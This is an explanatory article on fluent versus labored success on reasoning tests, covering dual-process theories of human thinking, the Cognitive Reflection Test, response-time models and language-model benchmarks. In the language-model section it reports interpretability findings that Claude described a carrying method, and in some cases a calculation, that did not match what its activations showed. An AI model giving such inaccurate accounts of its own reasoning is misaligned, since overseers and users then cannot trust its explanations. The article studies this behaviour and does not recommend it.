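# Fluent and labored success on reasoning tests, in people and in language models

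## Two ways to reach the same correct answer

Fluent success on a reasoning test is a correct answer reached quickly and with little sign of effort. Labored success is a correct answer reached slowly, with signs of intermediate work. Both terms describe performance without explaining its cause. Psychologists have long investigated whether two kinds of mental processing produce the difference. Researchers now ask a similar question about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these models also pass many reasoning tests.

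Two pupils both write 391 as the answer to 17 × 23. One has practiced this product until the answer comes to mind immediately. The other works out 17 × 20 = 340, keeps that in mind, works out 17 × 3 = 51, and adds the two. A teacher who sees only the answers gives both pupils the same mark. But the pupils should perform differently on a new problem, under a deadline, and when they have to do something else at the same time.

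Suppose the new item is 17 × 29. The calculating pupil needs 340 + 153 = 493, which is about as much work as before. The recalling pupil has no answer in memory and must guess or calculate. Grabner and De Smedt (2012), in *Oscillatory EEG Correlates of Arithmetic Strategies*, ran a similar experiment. Twenty adult students drilled ten products of a two-digit and a one-digit number for two days, about thirty times each, and then solved those ten and ten new ones of matched difficulty. They reported recalling the answer to 50% of the drilled products they got right, and to 9% of the new ones. Averaged over the products and a spatial task that the students also practiced, drilled items took 1.47 seconds and new ones 2.47, but accuracy was only a little lower on the new ones, 88% against 93%. These students could all multiply, so they calculated when they couldn't recall an answer. A new item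 lowers the recalling pupil's score only if the pupil cannot calculate. Otherwise, the pupil mainly takes longer.

A deadline should instead hurt the pupil who calculates. In *Oscillatory electroencephalographic patterns of arithmetic problem solving in fourth graders*, children took a median of 1.83 seconds for products they recalled and 7.98 seconds for products they calculated, and they got more than 90% right either way. Three quarters of the correct recalled answers came within 2.5 seconds, while three quarters of the correct calculated ones took more than 5.5. If the children could not have worked faster, a four-second limit would have allowed most of the recalled answers and cut off nearly all the calculated ones.

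The prediction about a second task is the least certain. The calculating pupil has to keep 340 in mind while multiplying 17 by 3, which uses working memory, the limited capacity for holding and manipulating information over a few seconds. A second task that also needs working memory should therefore interfere with calculation but mostly not with recall. Hubber, Gilmore and Cragg (2014), in *The Roles of the Central Executive and Visuospatial Storage in Mental Arithmetic*, told adults to solve additions by recall, by counting up, or by decomposition, which means splitting a sum into easier ones. While doing so, the adults watched boxes flash red and clicked whenever the same box had also flashed two flashes earlier. Compared with an easier watching task, this slowed counting more than recall, but it slowed decomposition, the method most like the calculating pupil's, no more than recall.

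Even the effect on counting did not replicate. Cragg, Richardson and colleagues (2017), in *When is working memory important for arithmetic?*, used the same kind of design with 122 children and adults. Accuracy fell from 91% with no second task to 88% with an easy one and 85% with one that loaded memory, and the drop was similar for all three methods. The researchers had no clear explanation for the discrepancy. Harder sums did produce some of the expected pattern. The memory load reliably lowered accuracy for counting and decomposition only when a sum contained a two-digit number, but it lowered accuracy for recall on both small and large sums. So a second task may distinguish the pupils on something as hard as 17 × 29, but there is poor evidence that it leaves recall unaffected.

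### Four contrasts that are easy to confuse

Both pupils answer correctly, but they differ in speed, effort and generality. The pupil who recalls the product answers faster than the one who calculates it in steps. Recall also feels easier because it takes up less attention and working memory. But remembering a single product helps only with that problem, while multiplication in steps works for any pair of numbers.

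These contrasts don't always line up, because a shortcut can be slower than a general procedure. Suppose a test asks for 17 × 23 and offers the options 340, 391, 407 and 486. Because 7 × 3 = 21, the answer has to end in 1, and only 391 does. Checking the last digit is a heuristic, a shortcut that gives the right answer on typical items and fails on an identifiable class of others, here the items where a wrong option also ends in the right digit. A pupil who has just discovered this shortcut may take longer to use it than a well-practiced pupil takes to do the full multiplication.

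Both correct and incorrect answers can be fast or slow. In *Distinguishing Fast and Slow Processes in Accuracy*, Coomans, Hofman and colleagues (2016) analyzed answers from 18,744 users of Math Garden, an online practice program for children, to problems that included 100 × 3000. They counted an answer as fast if it came in the first 10 of the 20 seconds allowed. They found that 49% of the children were fast and right, 25% slow and right, 15% fast and wrong, and 11% slow and wrong. Quick answers are also usually not careless on reasoning problems with a tempting wrong answer. According to *Single-Heuristic Reasoning*, time pressure and memory load reduce the share of analytical answers only slightly.

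In the addition experiment by Cragg and colleagues, speed was not a reliable sign of low effort or high accuracy. Recall was the fastest method, but it suffered under memory load like the others and was the least accurate. Adults with no second task got 90% right by recall and at least 95% by counting. Part of that gap may come from the instructions, which required people to recall answers they might have preferred to work out.

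### What a test score measures

The contrasts rest on a distinction between an ability and a process. *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests* (De Boeck and Jeon, 2019) defines an ability as a level of performance and a process as the activity involved in reaching an outcome. A test score adds up outcomes, so it measures the level. If a test contained only products that the recalling pupil had drilled, both pupils could score 100%. The score would accurately measure how well they do on those products, but it wouldn't show why they do well.

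That gap matters when someone wants to act on the score. A teacher who knew the process would give lessons in multiplication to the pupil who recalled the answer and more practice to the pupil who calculated it. Knowing the process can also undermine a score. De Boeck and Jeon give the example of a lucky guess, which raises the total without any of the ability that the total is meant to reflect.

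Response time can hint at how a person reached a correct answer, but it does not identify the process. *Magnetoencephalography reveals differences in brain activations for fast and slow responses* sorted correct answers to one-digit multiplication problems into fast and slow ones separately for each participant, so each person produced both kinds. A slow correct answer to 7 × 8 might come from calculation, or from recall delayed by a moment's inattention.

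Automatic processing, once triggered, needs neither working memory nor intention. Deliberate processing depends on working memory and proceeds by controlled steps. Dual-process theories in psychology treat these as distinct kinds of thinking, but arithmetic mixes them. *Transcranial random noise stimulation mitigates increased difficulty in an arithmetic learning task* distinguishes learning by drill from learning by calculation and adds that people typically combine the two. The calculating pupil recalls the answer to 7 × 3 from memory in the middle of an otherwise deliberate procedure.

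### The same question for a language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It is a neural network, made up of a very large number of simple units arranged in layers. Developers adjust the strengths of the connections between these units during training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the network turns its input into increasingly abstract representations as the information moves from layer to layer.

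Given the text "17 × 23 =", the network converts each token into a list of numbers and runs these lists through all its layers in order. This run is called a forward pass, and the numbers computed at each layer are called activations. At the end of the pass, the network assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and the software picks one. To get another token, the software adds the one it picked to the text and runs the network again. The number of layers is the same however hard the question is, so one forward pass allows only a limited number of steps that build on each other.

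Reasoning models get around this limit. They are language models trained to write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. If the trace contains "17 × 20 = 340", then 340 becomes part of the input to every later forward pass, and the network can use it as a pupil uses a figure on scratch paper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something dark that is ground and then drowned. A model without a trace answers "sugar cube" and defends it. A reasoning model compares a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues, and answers "coffee bean".

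Even on simple sums, a model that answers at once can be calculating, unlike a pupil who recalls the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network computed the sum's approximate size, another computed its last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. The study found neither a memorized table nor the method taught in school. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

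*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) supports the same conclusion with evidence from a different model, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. It used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations. Information about the sum became readable in a regular order across layers, which favors staged computation over rote recall, at least for simple additions like those in the model's training data. An answer produced in a single forward pass can therefore take several steps to compute.

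Written steps are not reliable evidence of deliberate reasoning either, because a model may not have done the calculation it writes out. Anthropic found that in some cases, when Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, Claude's output described running a calculation, but the researchers could detect no trace of one in its activations. The meaning of "automatic" and "deliberate" for such a system is also in dispute.

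### From a benchmark score to an unfamiliar item

Developers test language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers often report the results as if they were general capabilities. In human testing, that step requires construct validity, meaning good grounds to think that a test measures the capability it is supposed to measure. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) compares several accounts of what those grounds are. On one account, scores must correlate with measures of other traits as a theory predicts. Another, which the psychometricians Messick and Kane developed, concerns the evidence and assumptions that lead from a score to its interpretation. On either account, a high score on a "reasoning"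 test does not by itself prove reasoning.

If a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data, a problem known as data contamination, the model may be like a pupil tested on products they have already drilled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists contamination as one reason test results are a poor guide to performance in real use. Even without contamination, results could be misleading if the model uses a heuristic, like the last-digit trick, that works throughout the benchmark but fails elsewhere.

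A tester can find out how a model does on unfamiliar items by giving it some, without knowing anything about its processes. Predicting such performance does not always require that knowledge either. The statistical model in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* estimates capabilities from a large collection of benchmark results and model size, without evidence about processes. It predicted scores on benchmarks unlike those used to fit it more accurately than scaling-law models did, which start from the relation between a model's size and its performance. But no set of new items covers every case, and evidence about process is most useful here for choosing which items to try. A tester who suspects the last-digit trick knows to add wrong options that end in the right digit, whereas a tester who only changes the numbers might never catch it. The evidence does not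 show how the model will do on those items, since a model that recalls one answer may still be able to work out the next, as the students in the drill experiment could.

### One kind of processing or two

There may not be two distinct kinds of processing, although the pupils' example makes the distinction look obvious. With practice, a pupil can go from multiplying in steps to recalling the answer, with recall supplying more of the steps along the way, and it is hard to say at what point one kind would give way to the other. De Boeck and Jeon allow that automated and controlled processing may form either a dichotomy or a continuum. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* reports a similar challenge to dual-process theories, that people's processing may differ only in degree from one occasion to the next, for example in how much it involves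 working memory.

Results so far are mixed. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) had 128 people choose between two stocks sixty times, using advice from four experts with known track records. Some were told to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the others to take their time and reflect. The reflective group took much longer and chose somewhat better. But the same computational model, in which the evidence and the options adjust to each other until they settle, fitted most people best in both groups. The instruction to reflect did not move people toward step-by-step rules. In children's arithmetic, however, Coomans and colleagues found that statistical models fitted far better when they treated fast and slow answers separately. They cautioned that this does not show what goes on inside any one child.

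Even a large difference in speed is therefore compatible with either view, as is a difference in how much text a model writes before it answers. For both people and language models, the question is whether any pattern of measurements shows two kinds of processing rather than one kind used in different amounts.

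## Automatic and deliberate thinking in people

Dual-process theorists agree that people think in two ways, but not on how to distinguish them. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) proposed defining automatic processing (Type 1) by its autonomy and deliberate processing (Type 2) by its dependence on working memory, a definition that fits both of their theories. Deliberate processing also lets people reason about hypothetical situations. A chess player who considers what would happen if the queen moved has to keep the imagined board apart from the real one. Stanovich calls the ability to do this cognitive decoupling.

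On this definition, the other familiar differences are only correlates and need not hold in every case. Automatic processing tends to be fast and effortless, deliberate processing tends to be slow and effortful, and on many reasoning tests the errors come mostly from automatic processing. But people can also deliberate quickly and casually, and deliberation can lead to a wrong answer. Rules become automatic with enough practice, so an expert can be both fast and right. Automatic processing does well where practice has taught people useful cues, and badly where there are no such cues or where someone else has arranged the cues for profit, as in the layout of a supermarket.

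### Whether the features occur together

Much of the criticism of dual-process theories concerns the longer list of features. Keren and Schul, whose 2009 critique Evans and Stanovich answer, objected that the features do not always occur together. They also pointed out that listing the features as pairs of opposites allows researchers to propose two systems that differ in kind. Melnikoff and Bargh made a similar case in 2018 about four features: whether a process is conscious, intentional, controllable, and efficient (needing little attention). An experienced driver steers intentionally but with little attention, so steering fits neither standard profile. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer pointed out that six yes-or-no features can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways, but only two of those combinations would ever occur if the features came in two fixed bundles.

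Evans and Stanovich reply that they know of no theory that requires all the features of each kind of thinking to occur together. One feature is enough to distinguish the two kinds if every case of one kind has it and every case of the other lacks it. The other features can vary. They admit that tables of paired features, including one that Stanovich published in 1999, misled people on this point.

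That deals with the examples about speed or consciousness, but it makes the distinction depend heavily on working memory, which people use in varying amounts. Evans and Stanovich say in one place that automatic processes don't require working memory and in another that they make minimal demands on it. In the addition experiment by Cragg and colleagues, a memory load lowered accuracy even when people recalled the answer, which is about as automatic as arithmetic gets. Perhaps the load interfered with reading the problem or giving the answer. If not, the use of working memory looks more like a matter of degree than a way to separate two kinds of process.

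Some of the best evidence for a difference in kind comes from problems in which logic and belief conflict. In experiments from 1983, Evans and two colleagues asked people whether a conclusion followed from its premises. In one problem, the premises were that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. The conclusion, that some addictive things are not cigarettes, is true but does not follow, since the premises show only that some cigarettes are not addictive. 71% of people accepted it, but only 10% accepted an invalid conclusion that was hard to believe. When the conclusion was valid, 89% accepted it if it was believable and 56% if it was not.

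Time pressure or a memory load lowers accuracy on such problems and increases the effect of belief. Evans and Stanovich argue that if these conditions only made the task harder, people would guess more, and the effects of logic and belief could both disappear. They conclude that the load suppresses deliberation and leaves automatic processing intact. A critic who favors a single process could answer that people know both easier and harder rules and fall back on the easier ones under load. Evans and Stanovich find this implausible, partly because most people who solve such problems can explain how they did it, while they know of nobody who has given belief bias as the reason for a wrong answer. But this is a difference in what people can report, and Evans and Stanovich themselves define consciousness as only a correlate of deliberation.

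### Three ways to arrange the two processes

Theories that propose the same two kinds of processing can differ over when each one runs. Suppose a study has 996 writers and 4 construction workers, and a participant picked at random is strong. Is this person more likely to be a writer or a construction worker? The description suggests a construction worker, but writers outnumber construction workers by 249 to 1, so that answer is better only if strength is more than 249 times as common among construction workers as among writers.

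Evans and Stanovich favor a default-interventionist theory, in which automatic processing supplies a default answer, here the construction worker, that deliberation may or may not replace. In a parallel theory, such as the one Sloman proposed in 1996, both kinds of processing start together, and people have to resolve any conflict between their results. In a hybrid theory, automatic processing handles both the stereotype and the simple numerical principle, and deliberation comes later, if at all.

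*Fast and slow thinking* (2018) supports the hybrid arrangement with recordings of electrical activity in the brain. Two early signals grew stronger when the numbers and the stereotype pointed to different answers, which suggests that people take in the numbers without slow deliberation. They may still not be able to give the right answer that quickly, since resolving a conflict may take longer than noticing it.

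### The bat-and-ball problem

The best-known test of these theories is a puzzle about prices. Together a bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people answer 10 cents. If the ball costs *b* dollars, the bat costs *b* + 1.00, so

*b* + (*b* + 1.00) = 1.10
2*b* = 0.10
*b* = 0.05.

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. A 10-cent ball would mean a bat at $1.10 and a total of $1.20.

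In the bat-and-ball problem, people may answer 10 cents because they read "costs a dollar more than the ball" as "costs a dollar" and so solve *b* + 1.00 = 1.10. Subtracting one number from the other is a heuristic that works when the problem gives the price of one item, but fails when it gives the difference between two prices. Psychologists design lure items this way to make a wrong answer tempting.

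Bat-and-ball is one of three lure items in the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. In another, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and the question is how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. The answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but the tempting answer is 100. In the last item, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, and the question is when it covered half the lake. The answer is day 47, though day 24 is tempting.

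On the classic, default-interventionist account, 10 cents comes to mind first, even for people who end up with 5. Most people accept it, while the others notice that something is wrong and work out the answer. Success should therefore nearly always be labored. Correct answers should take longer than 10-cent answers, and people who must answer quickly while remembering something else should rarely get the problem right. People with more cognitive capacity should do better mainly because they are better at correcting themselves.

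### Asking for two answers

The two-response method shows whether people who end up correct started out wrong. Participants answer once under a deadline and mental load, then again with no time limit. *Adieu Bias* (Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) used this method with 147 native French speakers, on problems like the bat-and-ball problem and the one about writers and construction workers. It also used conjunction problems, in which people tend to judge a combination of two traits more likely than one of them alone.

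A bat-and-ball trial began with a cross shown for two seconds. Participants then had two seconds to read the opening sentence, which said that there were 140 adults and children in a park in total, and two more to memorize a pattern of four dots in a 3 × 3 grid. Next, the full problem appeared, adding that there were 100 more adults than children and asking how many children there were. Participants had 8 seconds to pick 10, 20, 40 or 60. The limit was 3 seconds for problems about writers and construction workers and 5 seconds for conjunction problems. Participants then rated their confidence and picked out the dot pattern from four alternatives. Finally, they saw the same problem again, with no time limit. The researchers discarded trials in which the first answer came late or the participant chose the wrong pattern.

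Franiatte and colleagues split the participants into two groups, one of which would later receive training. Before any training, 38% of first answers to lure items were correct in that group and 33% in the other. Final answers were correct 52% and 43% of the time, so thinking longer helped, but not by a large amount. Together with the share of trials on which people were wrong both times, these averages imply that about six in ten of the correct final answers had been correct from the start. Under the classic account, that share should be close to zero. Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Us What You Really Think*, cite a figure similar to the six in ten, 67%, from earlier work on mathematical reflection problems.

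Some of those early successes could be luck. The bat-and-ball items had one correct option in four, the writer problems one in two, and the conjunction problems two in four under the scoring rule, so blind guessing would have given about 42% on average. Franiatte and colleagues also included control items without a lure, such as a park with 140 people of whom exactly 100 are adults. About 90% of first answers to these were correct, so people were not guessing throughout. They could still have guessed on the lure items alone, if two answers seemed attractive. That is less likely as a general explanation, because Bago and De Neys had found in earlier experiments, reported in *Fast logic?* (2017), that people gave correct first answers fast and with high confidence. Their seven later studies of the bat-and-ball problem itself, in *The Smart System 1* (2019), also counted against the view that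 sound reasoning requires correcting a first answer.

A greater worry is that people deliberate before the deadline. Eight seconds is probably enough to subtract 100 from 140 and halve the result, even while remembering four dots. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, reports that shorter deadlines and heavier loads typically leave the results unchanged. But he grants that no experiment can completely exclude deliberation, because dual-process theories do not say how many seconds or how much load would rule it out. The method therefore shows that many people need little deliberation to get these items right, but it can't show that they need none.

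Training can make people's first answers more accurate. Between the two rounds of testing, participants worked through three more lure items of each type, and one group read a brief explanation after each item. For bat-and-ball items, the explanation showed the sums for both the tempting answer and the right one, without algebra. Correct first answers rose from 38% to 83% in that group, compared with 33% to 39% in the other. The trained group's final answers were 84% correct, so deliberation added almost nothing. Trained participants still did well on the control items, where the obvious answer is right, so they had not simply learned to distrust whatever came to mind.

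Three worked examples are much less practice than the arithmetic drills in Grabner and De Smedt's experiment. The trained group may have learned a calculation short enough to finish before the deadline, or the explanation may have drawn on arithmetic that these mostly university-educated adults already knew well. Practice without explanation has a less uniform effect. Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Extensive Repeated Practice Cues Intuitive Insight into the Bat-and-Ball Problem*, gave people 100 such items. People who learned to avoid the error were as likely to do so through immediate insight as through careful deliberation.

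The classic account also predicts that people with higher cognitive capacity are more likely to correct a wrong first answer. Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys (2020) found that capacity correlated .22 with making such corrections on two-response problems, but .44 with getting the first answer right. Squaring these correlations gives the shared variance, about 5% and 19%. People with high capacity seem to do well mostly because their first answers are better. Evans and Stanovich had listed independence from cognitive ability as a typical feature of automatic processing, which is hard to reconcile with this result unless the high-capacity participants were deliberating very fast.

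### How long people take and what they say

When there is no deadline, the time people take provides a separate test. Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017), in *Slower is not always better*, gave the Cognitive Reflection Test to 391 students who had not seen it before. People who took longer scored slightly higher, with a correlation of .181, which means that time accounted for about 3% of the variation in scores. The median times in seconds, with the number of people who gave each kind of answer in parentheses, were:

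| Item | Correct answer | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | 35.0 (117) | 19.4 (259) | 27.3 (15) |
| Machines and widgets | 28.8 (119) | 24.3 (209) | 34.3 (63) |
| Lily pads | 28.2 (163) | 25.0 (179) | 50.6 (49) |

Only the bat-and-ball item fits the classic prediction that correct answers take longer than tempting wrong ones. Its correct answers took almost twice as long. On the other two items the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and people who answered the lily pad item faster tended to score higher on the whole test. That item needs hardly any calculation once someone sees that the lake must be half covered the day before it is full. People who missed this and gave a wrong answer other than the tempting one took the longest.

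The tempting answers were not especially quick, either. People took a median of 19 to 25 seconds to give them, which includes reading and typing but leaves time for more than a first impression. Stupple and colleagues suggest that some people doubted the tempting answer but lacked the mathematics to replace it, while others spent the time justifying it to themselves. Skilled people, meanwhile, can calculate the right answer quickly. All of these cases weaken the link between time and accuracy.

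Fluency also varies from item to item within one person. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, a first-person essay, describes finding the answers to the widget and lily pad problems obvious but having to stare at the bat and ball problem for about a minute, distracted by the wrong answer. The writer, who says they hate effortful thought, scores two out of three on a test meant to measure it.

Byrd and colleagues got more direct evidence by asking people to think aloud during a verbal reflection test of ten items that need no mathematics. One item asks what place you are in after you pass the runner in second place. The tempting answer is first, and the correct one is second. Raters counted an answer as reflective if the person reconsidered an initial response or gave a reason for or against one. By that standard, among people tested in person, 19.8% of correct answers involved no reflection,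 and 28.5% of the tempting wrong answers did involve it. In an online sample, the figures were 31.5% and 24.2%. Thinking aloud did not noticeably change people's scores in the in-person experiment.

On this test, most correct answers were reflective, as the classic account requires. But in an earlier think-aloud study of the mathematical test, cited by Byrd and colleagues, 77% of correct responses began with the correct answer. The exact percentages are uncertain because the in-person raters agreed only moderately, a single researcher rated the online recordings, and someone who says just "second" may have thought about it silently.

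After each item, participants reported whether the tempting answer had occurred to them. The more often it had, the more often they gave it. Byrd and colleagues infer that people who reach the correct answer may not usually do so by rejecting the tempting one. They may have reflected without ever being drawn to it.

### De Neys's argument about the switch

De Neys uses findings like these to argue against exclusivity, the assumption that only deliberation can produce the correct answer to a lure item. Exclusivity concerns problems where a tempting answer conflicts with a rule of logic or arithmetic. Everyone accepts that automatic processing can be correct on other problems, since an adult knows at once that 9 is more than 1. De Neys finds the same assumption in theories of moral judgment and cooperation.

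De Neys's main evidence is the two-response results. He also cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in which constraints on deliberation lowered accuracy across many classic problems from 62% to 52%. If only deliberation could produce the correct answers, one would expect a much larger drop. He also notes that people who give the tempting answer are often slower and less confident on lure items than on matching items without a lure, even under load, which suggests that some trace of the correct answer affects them. A few studies did not find this pattern. De Neys concedes that a defender of exclusivity can always say the constraints were too weak, so he adds an argument that does not depend on them.

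People sometimes begin to deliberate without anyone telling them to. The usual explanation is that they detect a conflict between the tempting answer and the correct one, which requires them to already have both answers in some form. But if exclusivity is true, they do not have the correct answer until they have deliberated, so they would have to deliberate before they could detect the conflict that is supposed to start deliberation.

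De Neys considers several ways out and rejects them all:

- Perhaps a light form of deliberation watches for conflicts and calls in the demanding form. If light deliberation can produce the correct answer, people don't need the demanding form to get it. If it can't, it has nothing to compare with the tempting answer.
- A third system might compare the outputs of the other two. It would still have to wait for deliberation to produce one.
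- In a parallel theory, deliberation is always running, so it needs no trigger. But then people waste effort on easy problems, and they must either wait for the slow answer every time or act without checking.
- People might never start deliberating on their own when an automatic answer is available. This is at least coherent, but it leaves unexplained how anyone gets the bat-and-ball problem right without help.

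He concludes that automatic processing must be able to supply both answers, at least if people have a reliable way of deciding for themselves when to deliberate. In his own model, each automatic answer has a strength between 0 and 1, which depends largely on practice. With two competing answers of strength *I*₁ and *I*₂, uncertainty is

*U* = 1 − |*I*₁ − *I*₂|,

and deliberation starts when *U* rises above a threshold.

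Suppose the threshold is 0.6. Someone with a strength of 0.9 for "10 cents" and 0.2 for "5 cents" has an uncertainty of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and answers 10 cents without further thought. With strengths of 0.9 and 0.7, the uncertainty is 0.8, so the person deliberates. If they add up the prices and find that 10 cents gives the wrong total, the strength of that answer might fall to 0.2. Uncertainty is then 0.5, so the person stops deliberating and answers 5 cents, a labored success. Someone with plenty of practice might start with 0.1 for "10 cents" and 0.9 for "5 cents", and succeed fluently. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how one mechanism could produce both kinds of success, as well as the quick error.

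In this model, deliberation does not always favor the correct answer. A person might use it to look for reasons to keep the answer of 10 cents. *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning* develops this point and gives deliberation four functions: response control, response generation, response justification, and regulation. An experiment that treats deliberation only as correction would miss much of what people do in those 20 or 30 seconds.

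### Replies to De Neys

Some dual-process theorists replied that the field had given up exclusivity long ago. This is partly true. Evans and Stanovich had already written in 2013 that well-practiced rules run automatically and that automatic processing can lead to right answers. But they also expected that people would generally need to deliberate to solve problems that are hard to solve from past experience. This claim is weaker than exclusivity, but it still predicts that correct first answers to lure items will be uncommon. The two-response results count against it in cases where the first answers really were automatic.

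A different reply is that exclusivity holds in at least one area, mindreading, or working out what other people believe. Low and Watts (2013) compared where children and adults looked with what they said about a character who held a false belief. When the belief was about where an object was, three-year-olds, four-year-olds and adults all looked to the correct place in advance. When it was about which object was which, all three groups looked to the wrong place, even though spoken answers improved with age as usual. If looking reflects a fast process, that process has a limit that adults can overcome only by slower thinking.

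De Neys could answer that practice can make any conclusion automatic. But that would show only that some fast process could reach the conclusion, and the process that guides these eye movements apparently doesn't reach it, even in adults. Not everyone accepts this reading of the eye movements. Even if it is right, exclusivity could still be false for arithmetic, where adults have had years of schooling in the rules.

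Mindreading research also raises a problem for the idea that uncertainty starts deliberation. Ruffman and colleagues (2001) had children bet on which of two slides a character would come down. Younger children bet everything on the wrong slide while looking toward the right one. If the bets came from deliberation, these children deliberated without showing the uncertainty that should have triggered it. Being asked to choose may have been enough to make them deliberate.

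In *Not feeling right about uncertainty monitoring*, Newman and Thompson (2023) object that research on metacognition (people's monitoring of their own thinking) already addresses what starts and stops deliberation. In that research, a first answer comes with a feeling of rightness, and when the feeling is strong, people spend less time rethinking and change their answers less often. A weak feeling could start deliberation without any trace of the correct answer, so the circularity would not arise. But such feelings can mislead. Evans and Stanovich note that confidence discourages rethinking even on tasks where it is unrelated to accuracy. De Neys's argument therefore counts against exclusivity only if people start deliberating at the right moments more often than a vague feeling of doubt could explain.

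Other critics would drop the distinction between intuition and deliberation. Hayes, Stephens and Dunn (2023), in *Unifying theories of reasoning and decision making*, see little justification for it and propose treating reasoning as a decision that draws on several cues. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on Evans and Stanovich, argued that their theory of defaults and interventions already resembled the single-process view they opposed. De Neys says that his criticism of exclusivity applies whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree. De Neys (2021) had concluded that there was no good evidence to decide between those two views.

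## What response time shows about how a test item was solved

If recalling an answer is quicker than working it out, the time a person spends on an item should help show how they solved it. But people also take longer when the item is hard, when they check their answer, or when they read slowly. Correct answers to the bat-and-ball problem took longer than correct answers to the lily pad problem, for example, but the difference could come from the wording or the arithmetic.

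These influences can reverse the relation between time and success. A person who hurries on an item usually becomes less accurate, but across people the relation varies with the test. *The time on task effect in reading and problem solving* (Goldhammer, Naumann and colleagues, 2014) cites studies in which slower people did better on reasoning tests, worse on tests of basic computer skills, and about the same in arithmetic. It also cites a 1990 study by Neubauer of reasoning with figures, in which average time did not correlate with the test score. When Neubauer grouped the items by difficulty, the correlation was negative for the easy items and positive for the hard ones.

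Separating these influences makes response times more informative. *Inferring Cognitive Abilities from Response Times to Web-Administered Survey Items* (Junghaenel, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) analyzed more than five million response times from over 6,000 people filling in ordinary online surveys. Each person's average time and overall variability were poor predictors of their scores on separate cognitive tests. When the analysis separated how far people adjusted their time to the demands of each question from how far it fluctuated for no visible reason, the times explained 22–26% of the variance in the scores.

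### Time left over after allowing for the person and the item

The usual way to make this separation on a test is the hierarchical model, which the psychometrician Wim van der Linden published in 2007. It has one equation for accuracy and one for time. Molenaar and de Boeck (2018), in *Response Mixture Modeling*, use this version:

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *αθ* − *β*

ln *T* = *λ* − *τ* + *ε*

In the first equation, *P* is the probability that a person answers an item correctly, *θ* is the person's ability, and *β* is the item's difficulty. The discrimination *α* determines how strongly success depends on ability. In the second, *T* is the response time, *τ* is the person's speed, and *λ* is the item's time intensity, which is high if the item takes most people a long time. The residual time, *ε*, is what the person's speed and the item's time intensity don't explain. The logarithm keeps a few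 very long times from dominating the results. The model is hierarchical because ability and speed have a joint distribution across people, so abler people can be generally faster or generally slower.

Molenaar and de Boeck fitted these equations to 20 items and 2,000 students from a Dutch secondary school arithmetic exam. One easy item had *α* = 0.87, *β* = −1.42 and *λ* = 3.15. Suppose a student is somewhat abler and faster than average, with *θ* = 0.5 and *τ* = 0.2. For accuracy, the model gives

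ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = 0.87 × 0.5 + 1.42 = 1.855,

so *P* is 86%. The expected value of ln *T* is 3.15 − 0.2 = 2.95, which corresponds to 19 seconds. If the student answers after 12 seconds, the residual is

*ε* = ln 12 − 2.95 = 2.48 − 2.95 = −0.47,

which means that the answer took 37% less time than expected.

In this sense, a fast answer to one item can take much longer than a slow answer to another. A hard item on the same exam had a time intensity of 5.18, so the expected time for this student is 145 seconds. Taking 100 seconds would be fast on that item, while taking 25 seconds would be slow on the easy one. Anyone who uses the length of a language model's reasoning trace in place of response time has to adjust for the item in a similar way.

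The hierarchical model assumes that the residual time is unrelated to accuracy, so our student should have the same 86% chance of being right after 12 seconds as after 30. Local dependence, which is any relation between time and accuracy that remains after the model accounts for differences between people and between items, is common. Molenaar and de Boeck cite one analysis of large computerized tests that found it in 56 of 96 items and another that found it in 25 of 30, though they add that the dependencies may be small.

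The residual measures how fast an answer is relative to the same person's usual pace, so local dependence cannot come from some people being fast and able throughout the test. It must come from something that varies from item to item within a person. One possibility is a change in the kind of processing.

### Rapid guesses

Before looking for that change, researchers have to account for people who answer without trying. Test takers who are bored or running out of time may pick an option before they could have read the question. These answers are right about as often as random guesses would be, so including them makes fast answers from people who did try look less accurate than they are.

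Suppose that people who try to solve an easy item with four options are right 95% of the time when they answer fast and 85% when they answer slowly. If a fifth of the fast answers are random guesses, the accuracy of fast answers falls to 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 25% = 81%. Slow answers then look more accurate than fast ones, even though fast answers are more accurate among people who tried.

The simplest way to handle rapid guesses is to set a minimum time for each item and discard any answer that comes sooner. Mixture models avoid a fixed cutoff. The model that Wang and Xu published in 2015 treats each answer as either ordinary problem solving or a rapid guess, each with its own pattern of response time and accuracy. The software then estimates how likely each answer is to be a guess. Classifying answers rather than people helps because the same person may guess on some items and try on others.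 *A semi‐parametric within‐subject mixture approach to the analyses of responses* (2018) also starts from the possibility that people switch in this way.

Guesses and answers recalled from memory can both be fast, but accuracy helps tell them apart because a random guess succeeds at the same rate whatever the person knows. *Identifying Ability and Nonability Groups* applied a mixture model to a test of spotting language errors, looking for people who guessed and people who recalled answers. The results suggested that people either recalled the rule or did not know it, and that those who did not know it gained nothing from spending longer. Cheating is harder to distinguish from recall, since someone who has seen the answers beforehand is also fast and right.

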